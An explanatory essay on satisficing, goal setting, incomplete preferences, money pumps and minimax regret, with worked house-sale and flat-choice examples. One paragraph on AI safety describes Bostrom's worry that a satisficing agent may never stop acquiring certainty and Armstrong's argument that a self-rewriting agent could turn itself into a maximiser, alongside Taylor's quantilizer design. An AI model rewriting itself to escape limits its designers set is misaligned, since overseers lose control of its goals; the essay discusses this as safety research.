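Targets can also draw attention away from what they leave out. Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues made this one of their main complaints in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), arguing that researchers had overstated the benefits of goal setting and largely ignored its harm. One of their examples is the Ford Pinto. In the late 1960s, Ford set out to build a car that weighed less than 2,000 pounds and cost less than $2,000. It met both targets but rushed the car to market with a fuel tank that could catch fire when another car hit it from behind.

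Ordóñez and colleagues cite an experiment in which students proofread a paragraph with both grammar and content mistakes. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those asked to correct one kind in particular. In another experiment they cite, people solving word puzzles were more likely to overstate their results if they had an exact target, especially if they had only just missed it. Paying people according to a target adds to the temptation to overstate, but this experiment suggests that a target can tempt people even without a reward for reaching it. Ordóñez and colleagues thought that managers should treat goals like a prescription drug, with careful dosing and a warning label.

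Locke and Latham replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused their critics of relying on anecdotes, misreporting studies and ignoring the mass of evidence in favour of goals. They also pointed out that they had themselves written about the pitfalls of goal setting.

They were right to question the anecdotes. Nobody knows whether Ford would have built a safer car if its managers had just asked for a small, cheap one. But the large body of evidence doesn't fully answer the complaint, because most of the experiments measured what the target named. If a target for folding leaflets makes people fold more leaflets and answer fewer phone calls, an experimenter who counts only leaflets will report a success.

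The results of Epton and colleagues suggest that targets mostly improve the outcomes they specify. The effect was 0.37 when researchers measured exactly what the goal was about, such as weight after a goal to lose weight. It fell to 0.18 when they measured something indirectly related, such as weight after a goal to resist certain foods. The smaller effect is still a benefit, and these figures don't cover the neglected phone calls.

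The proofreading experiment comes closer to testing the complaint, but it tested a narrow request rather than an exact one. "Correct every mistake of grammar and every mistake of fact" would have been more exact than "do your best", and students who followed it would have looked for both kinds. But the editor would have had to think of both kinds beforehand, and of any others that mattered, such as a libellous sentence. If she says "do your best", she doesn't have to list them, but she depends on the proofreader knowing what a good text looks like.

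## Selling a house to the first good enough bidder

Someone told to do her best doesn't know when to stop. A homeowner who wants the best possible price has this problem with every offer, because a higher one may come next week. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people usually decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. He called this satisficing, as opposed to maximising or optimising, which means looking for the best option.

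### What the seller doesn't need to know

Economists usually described an "economic man" who knows his options and their consequences, has stable preferences among them, and can calculate which is best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does such calculations when a choice is at all complicated. The seller in his example regards any price of $15,000 or more for the house as satisfactory, so the seller only has to check whether an offer reaches that amount.

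One objection to treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory is that any sensible person would rather have $25,000. Simon answers that the seller may never have both offers to choose between, because offers often come one at a time and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Also, if extra money matters much less to the seller beyond a certain point, sorting prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory is a fair approximation of what they are worth to the seller.

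Simon thought that chess players save effort in the same way. A player who finds a forced checkmate doesn't usually look for another. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best possible one, he could choose a move in two test positions after examining fewer than 100 variations.

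The same idea can remove the need for probabilities. *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004), a collection of essays edited by the philosopher Michael Byron, opens with the rule that it is rational to choose any action that guarantees a satisfactory outcome. At a racetrack, someone who is satisfied to go home with his $10 can decline to bet without estimating any horse's chances. But the rule also lets him turn down a bet with wonderful odds, so he gives up some good opportunities for simplicity.

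Psychologists call the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results an aspiration level. Simon suggested that it rises when people easily find satisfactory options and falls when they don't. If three buyers offer more than $15,000 in the first week, the seller will probably hope for more. If nobody does for two months, $14,000 may begin to look acceptable. A seller who adjusts this way is more likely to sell eventually than one who holds to a fixed price.

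A seller who gets poor offers can also keep the price and look for more buyers. Simon says that more persistent people tend more to widen the search and less to lower their standards. When he gave friends and students a problem about a hot-dog stand, in which they had to take a gamble that could bring either a large profit or ruin, they were very reluctant to choose from the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

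### Calculating the best threshold

Suppose that offers for a house are equally likely to fall anywhere between €200,000 and €300,000, and that each one costs the seller €2,000 in advertising, viewings and mortgage payments. She knows this and has no deadline. The arithmetic is easier on a scale from 0 (€200,000) to 1 (€300,000), where each offer costs her 0.02.

1. Let r be the lowest price she will accept, and suppose that she has an offer of exactly r.
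2. If she pays for one more offer, x, it helps her only if x is greater than r, in which case she gains x − r. Averaged over all possible offers, the gain is (1 − r)²/2.
3. If this gain is more than 0.02, another offer is worth its cost, and she should raise r. If it is less, r is too high.
4. The best r therefore satisfies (1 − r)²/2 = 0.02. This gives 1 − r = 0.2 and r = 0.8, or €280,000.

An offer reaches 0.8 one time in five, so the seller needs five offers on average, which cost her 0.1 in total. The offers she accepts average 0.9, which leaves her with 0.8 after costs. This equals her threshold because, as Simon shows in an appendix, the best acceptance price is what she can expect if she refuses today's offer and waits for another.

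| Lowest price she accepts | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Left after the cost of offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (€260,000) | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 (€275,000) |
| 0.7 (€270,000) | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.783 (€278,300) |
| 0.8 (€280,000) | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 (€280,000) |
| 0.9 (€290,000) | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 (€275,000) |

Here, no other way of selling does better on average than taking the first good enough offer. Suppose the seller instead collected a fixed number of offers and took the highest. Even if every buyer waited for her decision, the best number to collect would be six, which would leave her with about €273,700, less than any threshold in the table. She would have to pay for all six offers even if the first were high, whereas a threshold would let her stop early.

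### How exact the threshold has to be

A seller who sets her threshold €10,000 too low loses about €1,700 on average, less than the cost of one offer. The loss is small because only a third of her sales fall between €270,000 and €280,000, and those bring in €5,000 too little on average. A seller who aims for "something in the 270s" therefore does almost as well as one who has worked out the exact figure. An offer of €279,000 is a borderline case, but refusing it is worth only €1,000 more than accepting it.

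Setting the threshold too high is riskier than setting it too low. At €295,000 the seller needs twenty offers on average and ends up with €257,500, not much more than the €248,000 she would have left after taking the first offer. A seller who is unsure of the best figure should err on the low side.

The seller needs to know much more to find the best threshold than to use it. According to Simon, calculating it takes virtually complete information about the probabilities of all relevant future offers. With a deadline, she also has to work backwards from the last day. Suppose she will get three offers at no cost and must take one of them. If she turns down the first two, she has to accept the third, which will be €250,000 on average. She should therefore accept the second offer if it is above €250,000. With this rule, she can expect €262,500 on average if she turns down the first offer, so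 she should accept the first only if it is above that amount.

Simon thought that people usually follow "a more bumbling kind of rationality" instead. They start with a fairly high price, watch the offers and adjust the price until somebody meets it, without calculating any probabilities. In the €200,000 to €300,000 example, a seller who starts at €295,000 and comes down by €5,000 after every refusal gets about €276,200 on average, only €3,800 less than the best possible result.

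Her method also protects her from mistaken beliefs. If no buyer will pay €280,000, a seller who calculated that threshold and stuck to it would never sell. The seller who lowers her threshold in steps would spend €8,000 on four offers she refuses, but could sell from the fifth offer onwards. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon allowed that adjusting aspiration levels might in the long run amount to the best choice, once the cost of searching is counted.

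### When a better option is free

All of this makes satisficing a good way to search when searching takes time or money. Philosophers disagree about whether it can also be rational to choose a good enough option when a better one would take no more time or money.

James Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, thinks satisficing, or settling for what is good enough, can't be rational. He describes Hannah, who wants the best price for her house but can't wait indefinitely for bids. She sets a minimum of $200,000 and will take $205,000 if someone offers it on the first day. Dreier says a defender of maximising can always accommodate the examples in this debate. Hannah's case is a clear one, since delay is bad for her and a threshold is a good way of allowing for that.

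Many apparent examples outside the housing market have a similar explanation. Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of Byron's collection, discusses Kate, who has had a good meal and turns down a friend's chocolates because she has had enough. She may be giving up the extra pleasure to watch her weight or avoid taking time off work. In the philosopher David Schmidtz's terms, she would then be satisficing locally to do as well as possible overall.

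Michael Slote argues in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985) that not every case works like this. He imagines someone at a desk in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full, next to a refrigerator of free snacks. This person would enjoy a snack but doesn't take one, and the reason needn't be a diet, a busy schedule or fear of spoiling dinner. Slote also mentions fairy tales in which someone with a single wish asks for enough money to be comfortable for life. The wisher knows he could have asked for more, but readers don't normally think him irrational.

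Slote goes further than Simon. He quotes Simon as saying that a firm with several options above its aspiration level will choose the best one it knows about, whereas Slote's moderate person sometimes knowingly turns down a better option.

In Slote's version of the house sale, a buyer makes a firm offer that the seller considers good enough. The buyer expects to wait three or four days for an answer because he thinks the seller may be out of town. The agent advises the seller to use those days, since a better offer may come in and the first one is safe. The seller accepts at once because the price is good enough, not because of anxiety or a dislike of haggling. In the earlier example, a seller who has a safe offer of €280,000 and gets one more offer for free gains €2,000 on average by waiting. Slote thinks she can rationally pass up that gain.

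The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that such a person has a reason to choose the option she chooses, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it over the better one. According to Slote, Pettit concluded that the choice is irrational. Slote replies that people don't always need a reason to prefer one option over another. If they did, they would be like Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to start with either. He also says that a moderate person does have a reason, because the better option is much more than she needs. This won't persuade someone who always wants the most, but the reason can still exist, just as reasons to help others exist even though selfish people aren't moved by them.

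The comparison with Buridan's ass doesn't settle much, because the ass's piles of hay are equally good and Pettit is concerned with options that aren't. The appeal to need is more serious. It explains why someone might not look for more than she needs, but it is less clear why exceeding her needs should count against an option already in front of her. If great wealth would bring worry or change her friendships, a maximiser would count these as drawbacks. If it would have no drawbacks, "more than I need" seems to show only that the extra is worth little, not that she would be better off refusing it.

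Slote concedes part of the claim. If a seller has firm offers of both $80,000 and $90,000, he agrees that she may as well take the $90,000, since taking it involves no grubbing for money and she may someday need the extra $10,000. That leaves mostly small pleasures like the snack and cases like the fairy tale, where the wisher will certainly never need more, and house sales are rarely like either.

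Part of the dispute is about the word "better". In decision theory, utilities normally summarise a person's preferences as numbers, so the option she prefers has the higher utility by definition. Choosing an option she considers good enough over one she considers better then makes no sense, unless she is acting against her own preferences. Slote replies that by this reasoning a person who dies to save others is pursuing his own greatest good, because he preferred to die. He uses "better" to mean leaving someone better off, and people can clearly prefer something that leaves them worse off. Even with this meaning, Pettit can ask what reason they have for preferring it.

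Dreier is more sympathetic to satisficing in ethics, because ordinary morality recognises that people can do more good than duty requires. This bears on requests, because people usually carry them out on someone else's behalf. A friend who spends an hour finding the traveller a decent cheap hotel has done what she asked, and another hour would be generous. But if the same web page shows him two rooms at the same price and one is plainly better for her, he has no good reason to book the worse one, even if he has searched enough, because booking the better one takes no more effort.

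The friend must also be able to tell which room is better. Simon noted that people comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no common scale for all three, but can set a minimum for each and so choose between jobs they can't rank.

### What people do when they search

Economists have tested whether people search the way Simon described. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, asked people to choose among sums of money, each written as a string of additions and subtractions. Working out each sum took time and effort, so people often missed the largest. The researchers recorded how each person's choice changed during the search as well as the final decision. Most people went through the options one after another, switched when they found something better, and stopped when they found one worth at least a certain amount.

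They lowered that value when the sums were harder. With ten options, their estimated stopping point was about 9.5 when each option involved three operations and about 6.4 when it involved seven. With forty options, the figures were 15.5 and 10.8. The drop fits the theory, because people should settle for less when each option takes more effort to examine.

People who saw more options held out for more, which doesn't fit the theory. In the house example, the best threshold depends on the spread of offers and the cost of getting each one, but not on the number of potential buyers. Perhaps people assumed that a longer list must contain something very good, which is true but doesn't make it any easier to find.

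The experiment doesn't show that these people were satisficing instead of optimising. The best way to search is often to use a threshold, so someone who calculates and someone who follows a rule of thumb may stop at the same point. The experiment also doesn't show that people had a particular figure in mind, since they may only have acted as if they did.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes as they chose from sets of different sizes. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and they decided when to stop by a rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. But they looked at some parts of the display more often than others, which biased their choices. Taking the first good enough option is open to this kind of bias because the result depends on which options come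 first. An estate agent who knows a buyer's threshold can start with the house he most wants to sell among those that meet it.

Psychologists have also studied whether maximisers, people who look for the best option, end up happier. In 2006 Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz reported that graduating students who scored high on a questionnaire about maximising got starting salaries about 20% higher than those who scored low, but were less satisfied with their jobs. This doesn't show that maximising makes people unhappy, since people prone to dissatisfaction may also keep looking for longer. Later researchers criticised the questionnaire for mixing high standards with indecision and difficulty in choosing. When Dalia Diab and colleagues measured the wish for the best option separately in 2008, they found little sign that people with high standards were less happy.

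### Agents that are never sure they have enough

Writers on AI safety have asked whether an artificial agent would be safer if it aimed for enough instead of as much as possible. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives his argument that even an agent whose only goal is to make at least ten paperclips may never stop, because it can always become a little more certain that there are ten. The goal limits how many paperclips the agent needs, but not how much it may check them. Its designers could let it stop at 90% certainty, but Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that an agent able to rewrite itself might find that the easiest way to reach such a target is to turn itself into a maximiser. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different design, the quantilizer, which is described in *New paper* (2015) from the Machine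 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks these by how well they should serve its goal and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was among the ordinary ones, so the expected harm is at most ten times what ordinary behaviour would cause. Bizarre plans remain unlikely even if they score very well. The protection depends on a good choice of ordinary actions, and Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

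## Choosing a flat without ranking every pair

Offers for a house differ mainly in price, so the seller in Simon's example can always tell which of two is better. Flats are harder to compare. Suppose Clara has to choose between two flats that each cost €1,000 a month. The one on Canal Street is five minutes from her office but faces a car park, and the one on Hill Road is forty minutes away but has a garden. After visiting both and thinking about them for a week, she still can't say which she prefers. Standard economic theory assumes that people can always compare any two options.

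### The completeness axiom

Economists call this assumption completeness. It says that for any two options x and y, a person considers x at least as good as y, or y at least as good as x, or both, in which case she is indifferent. Economics textbooks often define a rational person as one whose preferences are complete and transitive. Transitivity means that if she considers x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, she also considers x at least as good as z. Completeness leaves no pair of options undecided, just as a sharp boundary for a word leaves no case undecided.

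The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made completeness one of the axioms of their theory of choice under risk in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They proved that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if she gave each outcome a number, its utility, and took the gamble with the highest average utility. But Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, quote their remark that, instead of assuming completeness, it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither state a preference between two things nor call them equally desirable.

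The mathematician Robert Aumann built a theory for such people in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of all. Other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but he found this one hard to accept even as an ideal. A person will never face some choices, and others are too complicated for her to have any feeling about. He also described someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the gamble if the chances are reversed. She may be unwilling to name the exact chance at which her preference switches, and Aumann asked whether it is rational to force her.

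In Aumann's theory, each option still has a utility, and if she prefers x to y, then x has the higher one. But a higher utility doesn't prove that she prefers an option, because any two numbers come in some order, while she may have no preference between the options. Many different sets of utilities also fit her preferences equally well. Giving up the completeness axiom made the mathematics harder. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his main theorems was false as stated, and repaired it by adding stronger assumptions.

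Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok later proved, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2001), that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms. The person considers one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an average utility.

Clara's case is similar. Suppose she values the garden at €200 a month and the shorter commute at anywhere between €100 and €300. With both rents at €1,000, Canal Street is better at some values in that range and Hill Road is better at others, so she can't rank the flats. If the rent on Canal Street fell below €900, Canal Street would be better at every value in the range. If that rent rose above €1,100, Hill Road would be better at every value.

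Supervaluationists treat vague words in much the same way, and their account has the same weakness. Clara couldn't name the rent at which the flats become equally good, and she probably couldn't say that her indecision runs from exactly €900 to exactly €1,100 either.

### Writing a telegram

Leonard Savage, whose own theory of probability relies on complete preferences, described a further problem in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967): the "utter impracticality of knowing our own minds" in the way the theory requires. His example was a ten-word telegram. There are only finitely many possible telegrams, and the writer can dismiss most of them immediately. Yet after she has done her best, someone may suggest a clear improvement that hadn't occurred to her.

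A writer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words can form 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, too many for anyone to rank. Lipman thinks Savage's point goes beyond incomplete preferences, because the writer may not even have recognised some of her options as options.

Clara has seen both flats and can't rank them, whereas the telegram writer prefers the better wording to her own as soon as she hears it. The writer just hadn't thought of that wording, and being more exact about what she wanted wouldn't have supplied it. A friend can help the writer by suggesting wordings. Suggestions may help Clara too, if one of them is a flat she prefers to both, but she still won't know how to rank Canal Street and Hill Road.

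### Taking ten euros off the rent

When Clara says she can't decide, she might be indifferent. A small change in rent can show whether she is. Suppose the landlord on Canal Street lowers the rent from €1,000 to €990, which she certainly prefers. If she was indifferent between the two flats at €1,000 each, she should now prefer Canal Street, because it was as good to her as Hill Road and is now better. If she still can't decide, she wasn't indifferent.

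Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Elliott Thornley says that someone in Clara's position has a "preferential gap". In his example, a person who has no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown at given salaries will probably still have none if one salary goes up by a dollar.

One objection is that the improvement may be too small to matter to Clara. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce pointed out that nobody can taste an extra hundredth of a gram of sugar in a cup of coffee, but if each cup in a row has that much more than the one before, anyone can taste the difference between the first and last cups when the row is long enough. Clara might likewise be indifferent to any difference below some threshold. But she notices €10 when she compares two rents for the same flat, so a single threshold for all her choices would have to be less than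 €10. Hill Road could then seem about equal to Canal Street only over a range of less than €20 in Canal Street's rent. If she can't rank the flats at any Canal Street rent from €900 to €1,100, her threshold can't be the explanation.

A harder objection to answer is that Clara has a preference but doesn't know it yet. After a month on Hill Road, she might find that she hates the train and feel that she would have chosen Canal Street if she had known herself better. Someone who is unsure which flat suits her won't be swayed by €10 either, so the test can't distinguish her from someone who has no preference. The difference matters if a friend is helping Clara to choose. Trying the commute for a few days may reveal a preference she already has, but if she has none, it can only give her a new one.

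### The best flat and a flat that nothing beats

A person who can't rank every pair of flats still has to choose one. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two meanings of "choosing the best". A best option is at least as good as every other option. An option is maximal if she doesn't prefer any other to it. If her preferences are complete, the two are the same, since an option that isn't worse than another must be at least as good. If her preferences are incomplete, there may be several maximal options and no best one.

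Suppose Clara has three offers: Canal Street at €990 from one agent, the same flat at €1,000 from another, and Hill Road at €1,000. The first offer beats the second. No offer beats the first or the third, but neither is best, because she can't say that either is at least as good as the other. She can reasonably take either one.

Sen applied this to Buridan's ass. He found it more interesting to suppose that the ass can't rank the two piles of hay than that they are equally good. Neither pile is then the best, but both are better than starving, so the ass should eat one of them. It goes wrong by waiting for a best option when it only needs one that no other option beats.

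Clara's choice therefore differs from satisficing as Slote defended it, because if she takes Hill Road, she isn't turning down anything she considers better. If she asks a friend to find the best flat on the list, the friend may be unable to do so, however careful the search. She can instead ask for a flat that she wouldn't want to swap for any other on the list, and there is always one if the list is finite and her preferences don't go round in a circle.

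### How an agent could charge Clara €100

The main argument that preferences should be complete is that gaps in them could cost a person money. Suppose Clara already has the lease on Canal Street at €990 and can't rank it against Hill Road.

1. An agent offers her Hill Road at €1,000 in exchange. She has no preference for the flat she has, so she agrees.
2. The agent then offers her Canal Street at €1,000. She has no preference between this and Hill Road either, so she agrees again.
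3. She is back on Canal Street and pays €10 a month more than she did at the start.

Philosophers call such a series a money pump. Clara never accepted anything she considered worse than what she had at the time, yet she ended up with something she considers worse than what she started with. The agent could keep raising the rent on each flat by €10 every time she returned to it. After ten returns to Canal Street she would be paying €1,090.

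Someone with complete and transitive preferences won't make both swaps. If she likes Hill Road at least as much as Canal Street at €990, she must like it more than Canal Street at €1,000, so she will refuse the second swap. If she likes Hill Road less than Canal Street at €990, she will refuse the first.

This money pump is weaker than the one economists use against circular preferences. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x wants every swap and will pay a little for each. Clara has no reason to refuse the agent's offers but no reason to accept them either, so the argument shows only that she could lose money. Johan Gustafsson, who argues for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), replies in effect that this is bad enough, because it would be strange if a series of rational steps could lead to a result she was bound to regret.

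### Remembering what you turned down

Clara can protect herself by never taking an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. When the agent offers her Canal Street at €1,000, she refuses, because she gave it up at €990. By her own standards, refusing doesn't leave her worse off, because she doesn't prefer Canal Street at €1,000 to the flat she keeps. Thornley defends a policy of this kind.

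Gustafsson objects that the past shouldn't matter in this way. Suppose that Dora has the same preferences as Clara and also lives on Hill Road, but has never had another lease. The agent offers both women Canal Street at €1,000. Their options and prospects are now identical, but the policy allows Dora to accept and requires Clara to refuse. The difference depends entirely on a €990 lease that neither can have any more. Gustafsson's principle of decision-tree separability is that what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen. Clara's refusal may look like the mistake of sitting through a dull film because you paid for the ticket.

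The comparison with the film isn't quite fair. The person at the cinema chooses something she likes less because of the past, whereas Clara's preferences allow either option and her history only helps her pick one. Thornley also points out that the argument began as a warning that people with incomplete preferences will lose money, but someone who follows the policy doesn't. To show that she is irrational, a critic now has to defend the principle about the past separately, and she can reject that principle without losing money.

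The policy has practical drawbacks. Clara has to remember every offer she has refused, and she needs to look ahead before she refuses one. If she gives up Canal Street at €990 and the lease on Hill Road falls through, the only flat left may be Canal Street at €1,000. Applied literally, the policy would then leave her without a flat. She needs an exception for when every remaining option is worse than something she has refused, and using it here would cost her €10 a month. A person with complete preferences can also lose money by giving up one offer for another that falls through, so this risk isn't unique to people with incomplete preferences.

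A subtler worry is that the policy may gradually fill in the gaps in Clara's preferences. Once she has turned down Canal Street at €990, she behaves as though she preferred Hill Road to Canal Street at any higher rent. After enough refusals, an observer might not be able to tell her from someone with a complete ranking. The philosopher Sami Petersen calls this effect trammelling. He worked out a formal rule for choosing with incomplete preferences and proved that a person who follows it won't pursue a plan that is worse by her own standards than another available to her. If Clara can see all the offers in advance, she can still aim for any of the unbeaten ones, so the rule doesn't decide between Canal Street at €990 and Hill Road for her. Her later choices depend on which one she chose, but that is true of anybody who makes a choice and sticks to it.

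Clara therefore has a reason to keep a record of the offers she refuses, but not to invent a ranking. An invented ranking would also protect her from the agent, but it could lead her to refuse a flat she might as well have taken.

### Do people have these gaps?

Missing preferences are hard to observe because experiments normally record choices, and a person who has to choose will choose something. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) therefore let people pay a small amount to postpone choosing between gambles. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay, since either gamble will do. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. This assumes that people had no other reason to delay, but someone might also pay to wait because she expects to know her own preferences better later.

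Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from standard theory because they sometimes hesitated, not because their choices were inconsistent. Most of these people's behavior was explained better by a model with transitive but incomplete preferences, in which a person chooses when she can identify a best option and otherwise defers. In Sen's terms, these people were holding out for the best option when an unbeaten one was available.

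People who had to choose were less consistent at first, but there was some evidence that they were learning their preferences as they went, without new outside information. Having to choose may therefore help people form preferences, but their first answers weren't necessarily a good guide to what they wanted.

Nielsen and Rigotti asked their 639 main participants to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's online word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. For each pair, participants could say that they preferred one gamble, ranked the two exactly the same, or didn't know how they ranked them.

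Someone might not know for two reasons. She may be unsure about the chances. If the chance of a verb is 30%, the first gamble pays $9.60 on average and the second pays $10.40, but if it is 50%, they pay $10 and $8. If she thinks only that the chance is between 30% and 50%, she can't rank the gambles by their averages. She may also be unsure how much she minds risk. With a one-in-three chance of a verb, the second gamble pays 33 cents more on average but could leave her with $2. Even if she knows the chance exactly, she may not have decided whether the extra 33 cents makes up for that risk.

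To give participants a reason to answer carefully, Nielsen and Rigotti told them that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose a gamble for them in a question they hadn't seen. The algorithm ignored any pair they said they couldn't rank, so a person who guessed risked giving it false information about their tastes.

About 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave it did so 3.3 times out of 50 on average, and nobody did so more than 17 times. They took longest over these questions, which suggests that they weren't just clicking through. Being unsure about the chances made little difference. Among those who were unsure, 43% said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, compared with 36% of those who felt certain. When Nielsen and Rigotti told other participants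 the exact chance, the same share said they couldn't rank some pairs. They concluded that the main cause was imprecise tastes. If so, more information wouldn't help much, just as a detailed map wouldn't help Clara decide how much a garden is worth to her.

When the same participants made the same comparisons without the option of saying "I don't know", they broke transitivity far more often. Gaps and indifference together explained about a third of these violations. Between the two rounds, 95% of participants reversed at least one clear preference. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as indirect signs of incompleteness, and count only 2% of people as showing no direct or indirect sign.

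The 39% is more convincing than the 95%, because someone with complete preferences who slipped on only 6% of the 50 repeated comparisons would have about a 95% chance of at least one reversal. Nielsen and Rigotti reply that people reversed themselves most on the questions that other people most often said they couldn't answer. That fits incomplete preferences, but it would also happen if the options in some questions were closer in value and people both hesitated and slipped more on those.

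Other experiments look for patterns of choice that no complete preferences could produce. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants behaved as incomplete preferences would predict, and that mistakes in choosing didn't explain the pattern. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, studied people who deliberately leave a choice to chance, who may be indifferent, want to hedge, or be unable to rank the options. After allowing for indifference and hedging with a broad range of models, they still found many choices that complete preferences couldn't explain.

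These studies show that gaps exist but are uncommon with simple gambles. Flats are more complicated than two sums of money and a dictionary. When Nielsen and Rigotti made their gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who reported a gap rose from 39% to 76%, so Clara's difficulty is probably more typical than the 3% figure suggests.

### What a complete ranking would cost

Even someone who could rank everything might not find it worth the trouble. Suppose Clara has a list of twenty flats and a friend asks her to compare them two at a time. That makes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.

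She doesn't need to compare every pair, because transitivity fills in some of the answers. If she prefers the first flat to the second and the second to the third, her friend needn't ask about the first and third. But twenty flats can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number still possible. Sixty-one halvings leave more than one order, so in the worst case her friend needs at least 62 answers. A method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 never needs more than 62.

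Finding only the best flat takes 19 answers. Her friend starts with one flat, asks her to compare it with each of the others in turn, and keeps whichever she prefers each time. Fewer answers aren't enough, because each of the other nineteen flats has to lose a comparison and each comparison has only one loser. If a comparison takes her two minutes, finding the best flat takes 38 minutes and the full ranking takes just over two hours. In the extra hour and a half she would learn, for example, which flat comes fourteenth, but she needs to know that only if the first thirteen fall through.

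The same method works, with a small change, if she can't rank some pairs of flats. Her friend asks, "Do you prefer this one to the one we're holding?" and keeps the flat in hand unless she says yes. "No" now covers any flat that she likes less, likes equally or can't rank against the one in hand. After 19 answers, the flat in hand is unbeaten. To see why, suppose that her friend passes over flat z while holding x, and later swaps x for y. She prefers y to x, so if she also preferred z to y, she would have to prefer z to x, and she has already said that she doesn't.

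Gaps in her preferences don't make it any harder to find a flat that she won't want to swap, but they do make it harder to describe her preferences completely. If she can't rank any of the twenty flats against each other, her friend can't infer one answer from another, so he has to ask about all 190 pairs to establish this. That would take six hours, but he could book a viewing of any one of the flats after 19 questions.

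### Choosing to limit the worst regret

Comparing flats in pairs still takes time, and the friend may prefer to ask about Clara's priorities instead. Suppose that he has narrowed the list to three flats and scored each from 0 to 1 for its commute and its rent, where a higher score means a shorter commute or a lower rent. A scores 0.9 for commute and 0.3 for rent, B scores 0.6 for both, and C scores 0.2 for commute and 0.8 for rent. He doesn't know how much weight she gives each. If w is the weight on commute and 1 − w the weight on rent, the totals are:

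- A: 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w
- B: 0.6, whatever the weight
- C: 0.2w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.6w

C is best if w is below ⅓, B if it is between ⅓ and ½, and A if it is above ½. The friend can choose without knowing w by considering regret, which is how far the chosen flat falls short of the best one. The friend works out the largest possible regret for each flat and picks the flat with the smallest. Savage proposed this rule, called minimax regret, for statistical decisions in 1951. In the 2000s the computer scientist Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed it into a method for making recommendations to people whose preferences are only partly known.

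Each flat's total changes linearly with w, so its regret is largest either when only rent matters or when only commute matters.

| Flat | Total if only rent matters | Total if only commute matters | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If he can't ask Clara anything, he should take B, which can't fall short by more than 0.3. If he can, the method of Boutilier and colleagues is to keep asking questions whose answers would reduce that figure, until it is small enough to accept. Here, a good question is whether commute matters at least as much to her as rent.

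If she says yes, w is at least ½. A is then at least as good as both others at every possible weight, so choosing it has a regret of 0. If she says no, w is below ½. C can then fall short by at most 0.1, when w is close to ½ and B would have been slightly better. B could fall short by 0.2 and A by 0.5, so he should choose C.

After a "no", he could also ask whether rent matters at least twice as much to her as commute. If so, C is best, and if not, B is. That would remove the last 0.1 of possible regret, but the question is harder to answer and gains him less. If he considers every weight equally likely at the start, his best choice averages a total of 0.60 without a question and 0.70 with the first one. Knowing her exact weight would raise the average to about 0.708. One rough answer therefore gives him more than nine-tenths of the gain he would get from her exact weight, and she is much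 more likely to be able to give it.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each weight is, so the friend would still choose B if he were almost certain that Clara cares mostly about her commute. The choice can also depend on a flat that nobody takes. Without C on the list, A and B would tie, with a largest regret of 0.3 each. C has the highest maximum regret of the three, but adding it raises A's to 0.5 and leaves B's at 0.3, so the friend chooses B. If he has reasonable estimates of how likely the different weights are, he would do better to use them.

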